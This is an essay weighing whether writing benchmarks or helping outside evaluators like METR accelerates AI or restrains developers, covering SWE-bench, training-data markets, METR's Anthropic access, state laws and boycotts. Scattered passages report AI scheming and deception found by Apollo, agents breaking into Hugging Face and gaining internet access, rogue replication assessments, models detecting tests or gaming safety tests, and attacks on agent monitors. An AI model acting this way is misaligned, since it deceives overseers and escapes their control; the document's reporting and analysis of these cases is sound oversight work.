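The original SWE-bench, from 2023, had 2,294 test problems from 12 Python projects. It also came with a training set, but *Training Software Engineering Agents and Verifiers with SWE-Gym* (2024) explains that this lacked the working software and tests needed to grade a model's attempts, so a model could only imitate the human repairs. The same paper introduced SWE-Gym, a set of 2,438 similar problems that a model could practise on, and said it was "accelerating research in this area."

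Researchers then automated the writing of problems. A system called SWE-smith creates tasks by breaking the code in Python projects. According to *Confucius Code Agent* (2025), it produced around 50,000 tasks from 128 projects, and training on them made software agents significantly better at benchmark tasks. *GLM-5* (2026), the technical report on a Chinese model, says its developers built more than 10,000 training environments from real bug reports and repairs in nine programming languages. But *SWE-rebench V2* (2026) says a shortage of such environments still limits the training of software agents.

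To make SWE-bench Verified, OpenAI worked with software engineers who reviewed 1,699 of the original SWE-bench problems and kept 500. SWE-smith produced 100 times as many problems. Developers gained much more from the method of combining a bug, a working copy of the software and a set of tests than from the original problems themselves.

SWE-bench probably led to capable software agents sooner, though nobody knows whether by weeks or by a year. Programmers already recorded bugs, repaired them and ran tests, so even without the benchmark, developers might have thought of training models the same way. But SWE-bench showed that the method worked on real software and gave everyone a common score to improve.

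By the time OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark, a higher score was much weaker evidence of programming ability. The best score had risen from 74.9% to 80.9% in the previous six months. OpenAI audited 138 of the 500 problems, chosen because its o3 model often failed them, and found serious faults in 82 of them (59.4%). A model that solved every problem except those 82 would score 83.6%, so there was little room left for legitimate improvement. OpenAI concluded that further improvements increasingly reflected how much of the benchmark a model had seen in training. Training on the answers raises a model's score without making it much better at programming, so it makes the benchmark a worse measure but doesn't speed up AI development much.

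Testers also changed the conditions. According to its *SWE-bench Verified* page, Epoch AI uses only 484 of the problems and significantly upgraded its scaffold in February 2026. A scaffold is the software that lets a model read files, run commands and make repairs. A better scaffold can raise an unchanged model's score, so scores from before and after the upgrade are hard to compare. Epoch now labels the benchmark "Flawed".

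### What developers pay for training tasks

The market for training tasks suggests that a few thousand questions from volunteers are a very small part of what developers train on. Barber and Denain collected figures on this market from their interviews and from other reports. If the volunteers' questions were a large part, contributors would have good reason to worry about speeding up AI development.

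| Item | Typical cost |
|---|---|
| One training task | $200 to $2,000 |
| One unusually complex programming task | Up to $20,000, but rarely |
| A copy of a website for a model to practise on | About $20,000 |
| A detailed copy of a product such as Slack | About $300,000 |
| Computing used to train a model on one task | About $2,400 |
| A supplier's contract | Often six or seven figures per quarter |

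Anthropic reportedly discussed spending over $1 billion on training environments in a year. At $200 to $2,000 each, the 2,500 questions in Humanity's Last Exam would cost $500,000 to $5 million, which is at most half a per cent of that amount.

The suppliers have grown quickly. Mercor, which hires specialists to write and grade tasks, took in $614 million in the first half of 2026, about 91% of it from companies that build foundation models, according to a report in The Information relayed by 茄子 (2026) in *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年*. Mercor pays about two-thirds of its revenue to the specialists. A rival, Snorkel AI, raised money at a valuation of $3.5 billion, according to Deutscher (2026) in *Training data provider Snorkel AI raises $350M at $3.5B valuation*. Chinese developers also buy from American suppliers. EconoTimes' *Reports Link U.S. Data Vendors to Chinese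 AI Lab Training* cites an estimate of about $500 million a year for the six largest, which includes other kinds of data labelling as well as training environments.

These sums support the view that one more set of questions adds little, but market price is a poor guide to the value of the first good test in a new area. The first person to find a way to grade a certain kind of work automatically gives developers a method they can pay others to repeat. A shortage of good graders also makes such a method more valuable. Barber and Denain's interviewees worried most about graders that a model could fool, and said making a reliable one took many attempts.

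Public benchmarks also help suppliers of training data find customers. Mercor's chief executive describes an industry "playbook" in *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy* (Foody, 2026): build public evaluations, train a model to cut costs, then train models for customers. Mercor uses the same experts and evaluation methods for AI developers and other businesses. An objector who helps write a supplier's free public benchmark may therefore be helping to sell training data, even if no developer trains on the benchmark.

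### Why rising scores don't show that benchmarks caused them

Scores usually rise after researchers publish a benchmark, but they would do so even if every developer ignored it, because models are improving at almost everything. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put 179 models and 38 benchmarks on a common scale. In their formula, a model's expected score is

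score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D))),

where C is the model's general capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and a is how steeply scores rise as capability increases. They estimated that the best models gained about 0.55 units of capability a year.

This gives a rise of about 1.0 unit over 22 months, roughly the time between the first results on Humanity's Last Exam and Claude Fable 5.2. On a benchmark where the best model scores 8%, the expected score would rise to about 75% if a is 3.5. The value of a is invented, so this doesn't explain the exam's actual scores, but it shows that general progress alone could produce a rise just as large.

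*One Capability or Many* (2026) similarly found that models' release dates accounted for about half of the variation in the main factor behind their scores on many benchmarks. This factor explained 74.5% of the variation that benchmarks have in common, and 59.6% after controlling for release date, but the estimated drop was so uncertain that the true drop could have been zero.

Researchers also tend to write benchmarks for abilities that models are just beginning to acquire, and companies tend to advertise the benchmarks their models do well on. Both habits would make a benchmark look as if it had caused progress that was already under way. Akhtar and colleagues found that older benchmarks are more often saturated, but one would expect this whether or not developers had deliberately worked on them.

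A better method is to compare similar skills with and without a prominent public benchmark. Suppose researchers use new, unpublished questions to measure how well models repair software in two programming languages. Over two years, accuracy rises by 30 percentage points in the language with a prominent benchmark and by 22 in the other. If accuracy would otherwise have risen equally in both, the benchmark added 8 points.

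Ho and colleagues didn't make such a comparison, but they looked for benchmarks on which models did better or worse than their general capability predicted. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than expected on SWE-bench Verified, and several Claude models did worse than expected on GeoBench, which involves interpreting images. Google's Gemini models tended to show the opposite pattern. Ho and colleagues call this weak evidence that Anthropic concentrates on programming and Google DeepMind on tasks involving images. It suggests that developers can direct progress towards particular skills, but Anthropic may have been aiming at customers who write software, and might have done so even if nobody had published SWE-bench.

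Mercor's *A benchmark map of the US economy* could help researchers find suitable pairs of skills to compare. By Mercor's count, public benchmarks cover 208 of 923 American occupations. An occupation counts as covered if at least five benchmark questions match one of its tasks. Benchmarks cover 29 of 36 occupations in computing and mathematics but only 12 of 89 among healthcare practitioners. Comparing programmers with nurses would be misleading, because programming is easier to grade automatically and nursing involves physical work. Comparing two kinds of office work would be fairer.

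Even a well-matched comparison could give the wrong answer about acceleration. If practice in one programming language makes models better at all of them, the comparison misses most of the benchmark's effect. If a company instead moves staff from one language to another, the comparison shows a large effect even though AI development as a whole has not sped up.

### Too weak to accelerate, strong enough to steer?

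Contributors sometimes argue both that their benchmark is harmless, because developers have their own tests, and that it's worthwhile, because developers will improve whatever it measures. These claims are hard to reconcile. An honesty benchmark can make models more honest only if it influences what companies work on, and if it can do that, a similar benchmark for research mathematics could presumably make models better at research mathematics.

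Opponents who think FrontierMath speeds up AI development by giving developers a target should also accept that a good honesty benchmark might make models more honest. Christiano doesn't face this problem, because he expected benchmarks to cause some acceleration but thought the benefit to the public would outweigh it.

Both claims can be true of a test that measures something companies have neglected. A company that already buys thousands of programming tasks gains little from a few hundred more, but it may have no good test of whether its model's answers mention when historical sources conflict. A historian who writes one could change the model's behaviour without making it much more capable. This would not work if the test mostly measured general ability, as about half of the safety benchmarks that Ren and colleagues studied did.

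Publishing the results while keeping the tasks secret also makes acceleration less likely. But it slows down steering the company, which has to write its own tests first, and this approach works only if customers or journalists care about the results.

Finally, a benchmark might redirect effort without adding to it. If a company with 100 researchers moves five of them from programming to honesty, its models become more honest and its programming work slows a little. If it hires five more people to work on honesty instead, the programming work doesn't slow. An outsider can't easily tell which has happened, and a fast-growing company can often afford to hire.

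### Which contributions are most likely to accelerate AI?

An objector who wants to avoid speeding up AI should worry most about work that gives developers something they can use repeatedly and can't easily get elsewhere.

| Contribution | Likely effect on the speed of development | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Writing automatically graded tasks for a developer to train on | Speeds it up, though one person's share is usually tiny | High |
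| Creating the first good automatic test of a valuable ability | Could speed it up noticeably, especially if the format is easy to copy | Moderate |
| Adding a few questions to a large public exam | Very small | Fairly high for the questions, low for the exam as a whole |
| Testing a neglected quality, such as honesty | Small, if scores don't simply follow general ability | Moderate |
| Writing secret tasks for an independent evaluator that publishes only results | Small, though companies learn of weaknesses and may advertise good scores | Moderate |
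| Checking a model's answers for a public body, without writing reusable tasks | Close to none | Fairly high |

Nobody has measured these effects directly, so the confidence ratings are judgements based on how developers train models and on the history of SWE-bench. Several rows depend on whether AI systems become good at writing and grading their own training tasks. If they do, human contributions of every kind will do less to speed up AI development, but otherwise specialists in fields that are hard to grade will matter more.

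An experiment could settle much of this question. Researchers would choose 40 narrow skills and write secret tests for each. They would then pick 20 of the skills at random and publish large sets of graded tasks for only those. Two years later, they would use the secret tests to check whether models had improved more at those 20 skills than at the other 20. Choosing at random would keep researchers from publishing tasks mainly for skills that were about to improve anyway.

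The experiment would need to be large. Suppose improvement varies across skills with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. With 20 skills in each group, the standard error of the difference would be 10 × √(1/20 + 1/20), or 3.2 points, and researchers could reliably detect only effects of about 9 points or more. To detect an effect of 3 points, they would need about 175 skills in each group.

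They would also need developers' help to tell whether public benchmarks sped up AI development or only redirected effort toward the skills they test. A company could let an independent evaluator see how often its teams ran each benchmark, which decisions the scores changed, and whether work on the tested skills took staff and computing away from other projects. Without these records, the experiment would show only that publishing tasks improves AI systems' skills in the areas those tasks cover.

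Some objectors would refuse to take part in the experiment because it involves publishing 20 large sets of graded tasks. Researchers could instead study benchmarks that are already published, which would give developers no new tasks but would produce a less certain answer.

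## Do outside evaluations restrain companies or lend them credibility?

An objector who won't write questions for an AI developer might still write them for an outside evaluator that reports to the public. METR is a leading private evaluator, and Britain's AI Security Institute does similar work for a government. Helping these evaluators probably does less to speed up AI than helping a developer. But if evaluators can't make a developer change anything, they may mainly help it look responsible, in which case an objector who worries about the companies' power would have increased it by contributing.

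An adviser to ControlAI, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligent AI, made this charge in a 2026 essay. The adviser thinks evaluations should get no further attention or investment, for three reasons:

- Evaluations prevent harm only if the law makes companies act on bad results, and no such law exists.
- Evaluators leave the public to prove that an AI system is dangerous, when companies should have to prove that their work is safe.
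- Evaluators call themselves independent but need the companies' permission to test models, and staff move between the two.

Both sides have an interest in the answer. The adviser ends by recommending ControlAI to people who now fund evaluations. Evaluators have grants to protect, and METR reports in its *Updates* that it raised about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026.

### What the laws require

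The adviser quotes a plan by Apollo Research, the evaluation group that Hobbhahn runs. Apollo assumed that regulations would require outside audits and action after worrying evaluation results. People who replied to the essay pointed out that regulations do exist, including the European Union's AI Act and laws in several American states. But three of the main state laws require little of what Apollo assumed.

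| Law | Takes effect | Main duties of large developers | Annual outside audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | January 2026 | Publish a safety framework, report critical incidents within 15 days, protect whistleblowers | No |
| New York's RAISE Act | January 2027 | Register with the state, publish a safety framework, report critical incidents within 72 hours | No |
| Illinois's SB 315 | January 2027 | Similar to California's and New York's | Yes, from 2028 |

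A safety framework is a document in which a developer explains how it will assess and reduce severe risks. California makes developers disclose how much outside evaluators helped assess a new model, but doesn't require them to use any. The law firm Morrison Foerster describes an Illinois law that the governor signed in July 2026 as the first state law to require annual independent audits of these developers.

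The adviser was therefore right that American developers could legally skip outside audits, though Illinois will change this in 2028. Europe is further ahead, because companies that sign the AI Act's code of practice are expected to get outside evaluations of their riskiest models. The complaint about bad results is better supported. A developer breaks the California or New York law by failing to publish or report, not by releasing a model that did badly on an evaluator's test. Even a yearly audit is too infrequent to control each release.

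Someone who replied to the essay thought that evaluators had often been instrumental in getting such laws passed, but gave no example. The evaluator METR did, however, recommend in a 2025 submission to the US government that the government prepare to require outside oversight of the largest developers' safety plans, "as future circumstances may warrant". METR also gives technical help to the European AI Office. This counts against the adviser's suggestion that evaluators simply take the companies' side, although the recommendation was cautious and there is no evidence here that any legislature acted on it.

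Another reply was that a law needs a working inspectorate. If competent evaluators already exist, legislators only have to require companies to cooperate with them, whereas a new agency would have to invent its tests after the law passed. Illinois, for example, will need someone to carry out its audits in 2028. The adviser answers that evaluators have drawn money and talent away from campaigning for laws. Neither side offers a way to measure this effect. Some people who build tests would make poor lobbyists, but donors could fund either testing or lobbying.

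### Who has to prove what

The adviser thinks the burden of proof should fall on developers, citing the 2023 statement in which leading AI researchers warned of human extinction. If experts disagree about whether a project could kill everyone, the adviser thinks its developers should have to stop until they can show that it won't. Evaluators instead look for evidence of danger in one system at a time, and a company can continue if they find none.

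An evaluation that finds no dangerous behaviour can be weak evidence that a model is safe. A model that misbehaves once in every 1,000 tasks would get through a 300-task test without misbehaving about 74% of the time (0.999³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.74). If customers gave that model a million tasks a day, it would misbehave about 1,000 times a day. The test is even weaker if the model can tell that it is being tested. Britain's AI Security Institute accepts the general point and says it does not aim to designate any system as "safe".

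A critic of the essay replied that evaluators didn't put the burden on the public. In countries such as the United States and Britain, people may generally sell a new product unless a law forbids it, so anyone who wants a restriction has to persuade the legislature. The critic's example was medicines, which American companies once sold without having to prove anything to the government.

The history of drug regulation supports both sides. In 1960 an American company applied to sell thalidomide, a sedative already on sale in Europe. Frances Kelsey, who reviewed the application at the Food and Drug Administration, thought the safety evidence was inadequate and kept asking for more. The drug was still unapproved when doctors abroad found that it caused severe birth defects. Kelsey could hold out without proving the drug harmful because a 1938 law, passed after a poisonous medicine killed more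 than 100 people, required companies to submit evidence of safety before selling a drug. As the critic would expect, it took a disaster and public pressure to get that law passed, but without it Kelsey could only have written a critical report.

METR sometimes asks a developer to make the case that its models are safe, although the developer can refuse. Anthropic publishes risk reports arguing that its models pose little danger, and METR reviews the arguments. In May 2026, METR (2026) judged that one of these reports, on the risks of AI doing AI research, did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied on a survey about how its staff used a model. METR thought the survey provided little evidence because of its small sample and the way Anthropic had framed the questions, and because earlier METR research had found that people answer such surveys inaccurately. METR expected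 Anthropic to revise the report.

This puts more of the burden on the company than the adviser acknowledges. But a reviewer can only judge the case a company chooses to make. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, warns that talk of auditing is premature because companies don't make structured, standard safety claims that an outsider could disprove. Researchers also have no settled way to measure whether a powerful model might try to undermine human control. AI evaluators don't yet have shared standards like the accounting rules on what counts as revenue, which let financial auditors check a company's accounts.

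### How dependent evaluators are

METR takes no payment from AI companies for its evaluations, but it accepts access to their models and free tokens, the units by which companies charge for using a model. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists 15 model evaluations from March 2023 to September 2026. METR did 12 of them in partnership with the developer, including every evaluation of a model from OpenAI or Anthropic. The other three covered Chinese models from DeepSeek and Qwen, whose weights anyone can download.

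*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (SE Gyges, 2026) argues that it is not. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had compared embedded evaluators to the government supervisors who work inside some banks. SE Gyges objects that bank supervisors have legal powers, while Anthropic can revoke any power METR has. METR also had only about 35 employees, while Anthropic had thousands. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a shared building that hosts some of them. An accountant with similar ties to a client might have to withdraw from an audit.

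SE Gyges also traces some of METR's money back to people with a stake in Anthropic. A programme at the RAND Corporation, a research institute, gave METR $10 million. Coefficient Giving, whose main donors are investors in Anthropic, had funded the programme. SE Gyges suspects that everyone involved expected the money to end up at METR but admits having no proof. The free tokens link METR to the companies more directly, because they are the companies' main product and METR would otherwise have to buy them.

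Defenders of evaluators reply that few people understand these systems well enough to test them, so some staff will inevitably move between AI companies and evaluators, as they do between Wall Street and its regulators. They would rather judge evaluators by their work than by their connections. The adviser answers that evaluators do much of their work in private, so outsiders have to rely on indirect evidence such as friendships and former jobs.

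Early in 2026, METR assessed whether AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start running without permission. It concluded that they plausibly could on a small scale, but couldn't yet make such an operation hard to shut down. The companies had no right to approve the published findings, which was an improvement on some earlier agreements. But METR acknowledges in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) that the need for good relationships with the companies affected its work. It objected to redactions only when they seemed fairly important. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant, and it tried not to invite comparisons between the companies.

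Any company could also leave the exercise without METR announcing it. Such withdrawals can make an industry look safer than it is. Suppose ten companies join and three get bad results. If two of those three leave unannounced, readers see one bad result among eight companies, or 12.5%, when the true figure is three in ten, or 30%. There is no sign that this happened, but readers would have difficulty detecting it.

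METR's candour makes it easier to trust, but its admissions support much of the adviser's complaint. METR needed the companies to take part again, so it designed the exercise with that in mind, without anyone having to bribe or threaten it.

### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a METR team was getting "employee-like access", an arrangement Amodei had compared to bank supervision. It also said independent evaluators shouldn't own shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six people received company equipment and desks, and that Anthropic could still require some sensitive findings to be redacted.

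METR used its access to study how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the work took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff from 12 August to 29 October. METR held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on test scores, computing, staff numbers and AI use.

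METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised by a figure of 1.3 or 3 times. Part of the evidence came from Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks. Scores on that index were rising at 1.9 times the earlier rate, but other reasonable analyses of the data gave anything from 1.1 to 2.9 times. METR guessed that AI itself caused about 80% of the acceleration.

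Readers can't check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR had the right to reveal that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on them, but not what they covered. The redactions matter because much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations. Researchers at both organisations were unsure how to combine it, and an outside statistician who saw it might have interpreted it differently.

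Anthropic said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers." Objectors who fear a catastrophe can't easily dismiss this reason, since they give the same one for not publishing good benchmarks. But the secrecy also protects Anthropic's lead over competitors, and outsiders can't tell how much each motive contributed. Brinsa (2026) notes in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that METR recorded the explanation without endorsing it, and that METR said readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal." A government agency bound to secrecy could examine the redacted evidence, which would give someone other than METR a chance to disagree without helping competitors.

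Anthropic had previously used its power over publication more sparingly. In March, METR (2026) counted five redactions in an Anthropic report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic had made four of them to protect intellectual property, and METR considered these appropriately labelled. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, disclose that Anthropic could have vetoed their October review but redacted nothing. That review relied only on a report that Anthropic had written, so Anthropic had far less to hide than when METR saw far more of the company's own data.

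### What METR said about Anthropic's own report

METR's access also revealed a difference between what Anthropic told the public and what it wrote privately. In its public risk report in August, Anthropic acknowledged a large speedup from AI but put it at less than double. In the private version, as Brinsa describes it, Anthropic's central estimate was a factor just below 2. The company thought this was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that a factor above 2 seemed plausible. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version. It thought "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

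The difference between 1.97 and 2 is trivial in itself, but Anthropic's safety policy has an early warning threshold for this kind of acceleration. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the company's July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, and also finds it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold.

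Five days after METR published this, Anthropic said in a securities filing that it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed in current ones. METR's criticism may have hastened the decision, or Anthropic may have been about to announce it anyway. Either way, the public learned that the August wording had been more reassuring than the private estimate, which a benchmark run on a released model could not have shown.

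METR's work also gave Anthropic some credibility. A respected outsider had agreed that the risk from the July models was low, and Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said many of METR's conclusions matched his own. But critics of the industry used the findings too. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, an essay written four days later, Mowshowitz (2026) treated the estimate as a reason for alarm and pointed out that people could still stop the companies. (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.) An evaluation that alarms a company's critics does more than promote the company, even if the company chose what those critics could read.

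### Has an outside finding ever stopped a release?

The ControlAI adviser knew of no model that a company had blocked, delayed or restricted because of an outside evaluation. The closest case was in 2025, when Apollo Research tested an early version of Claude Opus 4 and found so much scheming and deception that it advised Anthropic not to release that version, even internally. Anthropic released a later version, which it said had largely fixed the problem. Apollo's findings matched what Anthropic's own testers had seen, so it is unclear whether the company would have acted differently without Apollo.

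Outside testers have had more success with safeguards. In 2025 the US government's AI testing centre found that it could take over a user's session in ChatGPT Agent, a version of ChatGPT that could operate a computer, by combining two security flaws. OpenAI says it fixed the flaws within one business day. METR also lists exercises in which its staff spent three weeks attacking the systems that Anthropic and OpenAI use to monitor their agents, and found new vulnerabilities in both. Companies have good reason to welcome such findings, because repairs cost little and make the product safer to sell.

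Outsiders have also changed documents and tests. When METR (2025) reviewed Anthropic's first report on sabotage, both the report and the review went through several revisions. METR also recommended changes to OpenAI's risk experiments on gpt-oss, a model with downloadable weights, and later published an account of how OpenAI responded to the recommendations. None of these changes kept a finished model off the market.

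OpenAI and Anthropic chose the largest known pauses because of failures in their own systems. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, and on 18 August OpenAI announced a two-week pause in some of its reinforcement learning. It paused again from 20 September to 1 October, this time stopping training and testing of its most capable models, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. Cotra notes that Anthropic also reported slowing some training after the summer's incidents. METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack may have added to the pressure on OpenAI, but the pauses should not be counted as victories for outside evaluation.

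Public records probably understate what evaluators achieve. A company that expects METR to find a fault may fix it before the test, and a developer that drops a model after a private warning may never say so. But the adviser can fairly ask why, after more than three years of such work, the best example is a version of a model the company was already improving.

### The tobacco comparison

People who distrust industry-linked research often compare it to the research that cigarette makers funded. Mohamed Abdalla and Moustafa Abdalla made this comparison at length in *The Grey Hoodie Project*, a 2021 paper about large technology companies' funding of universities.

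In the early 1950s, studies began to link smoking to lung cancer. American tobacco companies responded in January 1954 with a newspaper advertisement promising to support research into tobacco and health. The organisation they set up, later called the Council for Tobacco Research, spent hundreds of millions of dollars over the following decades. Much of the science was sound, but a lot of it concerned possible causes of disease other than smoking. The companies could tell the public that scientists were still investigating, long after the evidence against cigarettes was overwhelming. In 2006 a federal judge, Gladys Kessler, found that they had conspired to deceive people about the dangers of smoking.

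Industry ties were also associated with different conclusions. In 1998 Deborah Barnes and Lisa Bero examined 106 review articles on the health effects of passive smoking. Of the 31 articles whose authors had tobacco industry ties, 29 (94%) concluded that passive smoking was not harmful, compared with 10 of the other 75 (13%). The quality of the articles didn't explain the difference.

Nobody could make the same comparison with METR's list of evaluations, because the only three done without company involvement were of Chinese models. A difference in the findings might reflect the models rather than the companies' influence.

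Unlike the tobacco researchers, METR refuses AI companies' money, and it has published conclusions that many readers found frightening. Tobacco companies wanted people to doubt that cigarettes were dangerous, whereas Amodei has called for AI development to slow down. First Proof is closer to the tobacco case on funding, since it accepts donations from AI companies, but it publishes all the evidence and hides the systems' names from its referees.

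In another respect, AI evaluators are worse off than the scientists who studied smoking. Richard Doll and Austin Bradford Hill didn't need a cigarette company's permission to ask British doctors about their smoking habits in 1951 and then record who died and of what. An evaluator who wants to know what an unreleased model can do, or how fast a company's research is going, has to ask the company. Evaluators also have to assess the risk of an AI catastrophe before one happens, so they can't wait for death records as Doll and Hill did.

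Cigarette companies used something very like a benchmark to sell "light" cigarettes. From 1967 the US Federal Trade Commission measured tar and nicotine by having a machine smoke cigarettes in a standard way. Manufacturers put tiny holes in their filters, which let in air and lowered the machine's readings. Smokers covered the holes with their fingers or lips and inhaled more deeply, so they took in far more tar than the machine had measured. The companies advertised the low official numbers to people who were worried about their health, and some of those people switched brands when they might otherwise have quit.

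An AI company can get a similar benefit from a safety test without meaning to cheat. Companies report scores on tests of whether their models are honest and obedient, but Cotra points out that it is hard to tell whether training has only taught the models to do well on those tests. An objector who writes such a test should therefore worry about how the model behaves when nobody is testing it, as well as who pays for the work.

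### What evaluators would need

An evaluator can restrain a developer only if it can see the evidence, survive without the developer's support, and tell people what it finds. Someone must also have the power to act on the findings.

| Need | What existed in early December 2026 | What was missing |
|---|---|---|
| Legal access | Anthropic gave METR access voluntarily, and Illinois will require audits from 2028 | A right to see unreleased models and internal data that a company cannot withdraw |
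| Secure funding | METR had about $71 million in commitments, and Britain's government funds its own institute | Permanent funding for private evaluators, and money to replace free tokens |
| Freedom to publish | METR could state its main conclusions and disclose redactions | A way for anyone else to examine the redacted evidence |
| Consequences for bad results | Companies had promised in their own policies to act at certain thresholds | A general legal duty to delay or change a model after a bad result |

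METR's funding has improved the most, but more money doesn't guarantee enough staff. *The situation we are in* quotes a description of METR and other independent organisations as "woefully under-resourced" compared with the scale and pace of AI development. These organisations were struggling to build benchmarks fast enough and carry out all the assessments that companies and governments requested. Specialists who help them are therefore harder to replace than people who add questions to a large public exam. Evaluators also need staff to protect what companies show them. METR disclosed two security incidents in 2026. In one, attackers stole a key to models that were already public.

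The consequences of a bad result are the weakest part of outside evaluation. New York can fine a developer with more than $500 million in annual revenue up to $1 million for a first violation, but not for releasing a model after a bad evaluation. Even if it could, the fine might not delay a release for long. A developer with $500 million in revenue earns about $10 million a week, so if the new model would raise revenue by 10%, a week's delay would cost about as much as the fine. For a developer with $50 billion in revenue, the fine would equal less than two hours of delay. To make a large company wait, a regulator would need much bigger fines or the power to forbid the release. Amodei, himself a chief executive, proposed in November that the government should be able to block risky training, but his proposal isn't binding.

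Courts could provide some of the missing pressure. If an evaluator warns in public that a model can help people make weapons, and the company releases it without better safeguards, victims who later sue can show that the company knew of the danger. That risk might lead the company's lawyers and insurers to insist on a delay that no regulator could order. An objector who contributes to the evaluation would help create that record. But a company that can redact the evidence from a report can also make the warning too vague for outsiders to act on, so the contributor would need to find out beforehand what the evaluator is free to publish.

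## Does refusing to take part change anything?

An objector who can't get acceptable terms from a developer or an evaluator can still refuse to contribute. Chu would refuse even if refusing achieved nothing. But many objectors want their refusal to change what companies build, or at least how they treat contributors, and whether it does depends on how companies respond.

### Exit and voice

The usual terms for this choice come from the economist Albert Hirschman's *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970). People who dislike what an organisation is doing can use exit, by leaving it or no longer dealing with it, or voice, by complaining, voting, protesting or otherwise pressing it to change.

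Hirschman became interested in the subject because of Nigeria's railways, which ran badly in the 1960s even though lorries competed for the same freight. When the customers who cared most about good service switched to lorries, the railway's managers felt little pressure to improve, because they no longer heard from the people who would have complained loudest and public money covered the losses.

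If every sceptical mathematician refuses to write problems for a benchmark, the organisers will be left with contributors who are less likely to ask who owns the questions.

Managers also have more reason to listen to a critic who might leave. The threat works only if they believe it, would miss the critic, and expect the critic to stay if they make concessions. Polak wants a ban on all AI development, so no concession a developer could realistically make would bring Polak back, and Polak's refusal gives the developer no reason to offer one. A mathematician who would write problems if the sponsor agreed not to hold the answers has more bargaining power.

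Hirschman placed boycotts between exit and voice, since boycotters leave but promise to return if the organisation changes.

### Why other people undo a boycott

In *Exit versus Voice*, Broccardo, Hart and Zingales (2022) used mathematics to examine whether concerned investors and customers do more good by leaving a company that harms outsiders, for example by polluting, or by staying and pressing for change.

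A boycott can lower the price of a product, which weakens the boycott because the remaining customers then buy more. Suppose 100 customers buy from a polluting industry, and each buys 10 − p units when the price is p dollars. The industry produces 100p units, so it makes more when the price is higher. At first the price is $5 and the industry sells 500 units. If 20 customers stop buying, the price falls to about $4.44 and the other 80 buy more, so sales fall by about 56 units rather than the 100 that the boycotters used to buy.

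| | Before the boycott | During the boycott |
|---|---|---|
| Price | $5.00 | $4.44 |
| Units the 20 boycotters buy | 100 | 0 |
| Units the other 80 customers buy | 400 | 444 |
| Total production | 500 | 444 |

The boycotters give up 100 units, but production falls by only 56, because the boycott lowers the price and everyone else buys more. Divestment has the same problem, since the share price drops when concerned investors sell, and less concerned investors buy the shares.

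Voting avoids this problem. Suppose a company could spend $1 million to prevent $3 million of harm to its neighbours. The clean-up would cost a shareholder who owns 0.01% of the company $100. If her vote decides the matter, she can make other people about $2 million better off, so she should vote for the clean-up even if she values a stranger's dollar at a hundredth of a cent. Someone who cared that little about strangers wouldn't give up anything to join a boycott.

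Broccardo and colleagues found that voice achieves the best outcome for society if most investors are even slightly socially responsible, whereas exit does so only if everybody is significantly socially responsible. If most investors are purely selfish, they outvote the others and exit works better, though neither strategy generally achieves the best outcome.

This doesn't show that objectors should work with AI companies. A mathematician who writes benchmark problems can offer advice, but the company can ignore it, and she has no vote on what the company builds. The people who do have votes may also have far more than $100 to lose from slowing down. If an objector thinks those people care mainly about profit or winning the race, her situation is closer to the case in which exit works better.

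In the invented market, anybody can buy the units the boycotters leave behind, but a company can't always replace a specialist so easily. If the only ten people who can grade a certain kind of proof all refused, the company would have nobody else to hire.

### Physicists and "Star Wars"

In 1983 President Reagan proposed a defence that would make Soviet nuclear missiles useless. This led to the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), which critics called Star Wars. *Discursive Choices*, a study of the scientists' boycott of SDI, describes it as "a dramatically escalated research and development program". When the Pentagon began recruiting university researchers in 1985, physicists at Cornell and the University of Illinois organised a pledge "neither to solicit nor accept SDI funds".

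The organisers wanted to deny SDI respectability as well as labour. In a version of the pledge reproduced by the American Physical Society, signatories warned that researchers who took part would lend their institution's name to the programme while its backers were seeking more support in Congress. Vera Kistiakowsky, a physicist at MIT, made the same argument in the newsletter of the Forum on Physics and Society (1986). She expected that if many academics took the money, officials would present this to Congress as strong university support.

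About 6,500 scientists signed in the first year, 3,700 of them faculty members and 2,800 graduate students. They included 57% of the faculty in the country's top 20 physics departments, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Scientists' 'Star Wars' Protests Not Likely to Cripple Program*.

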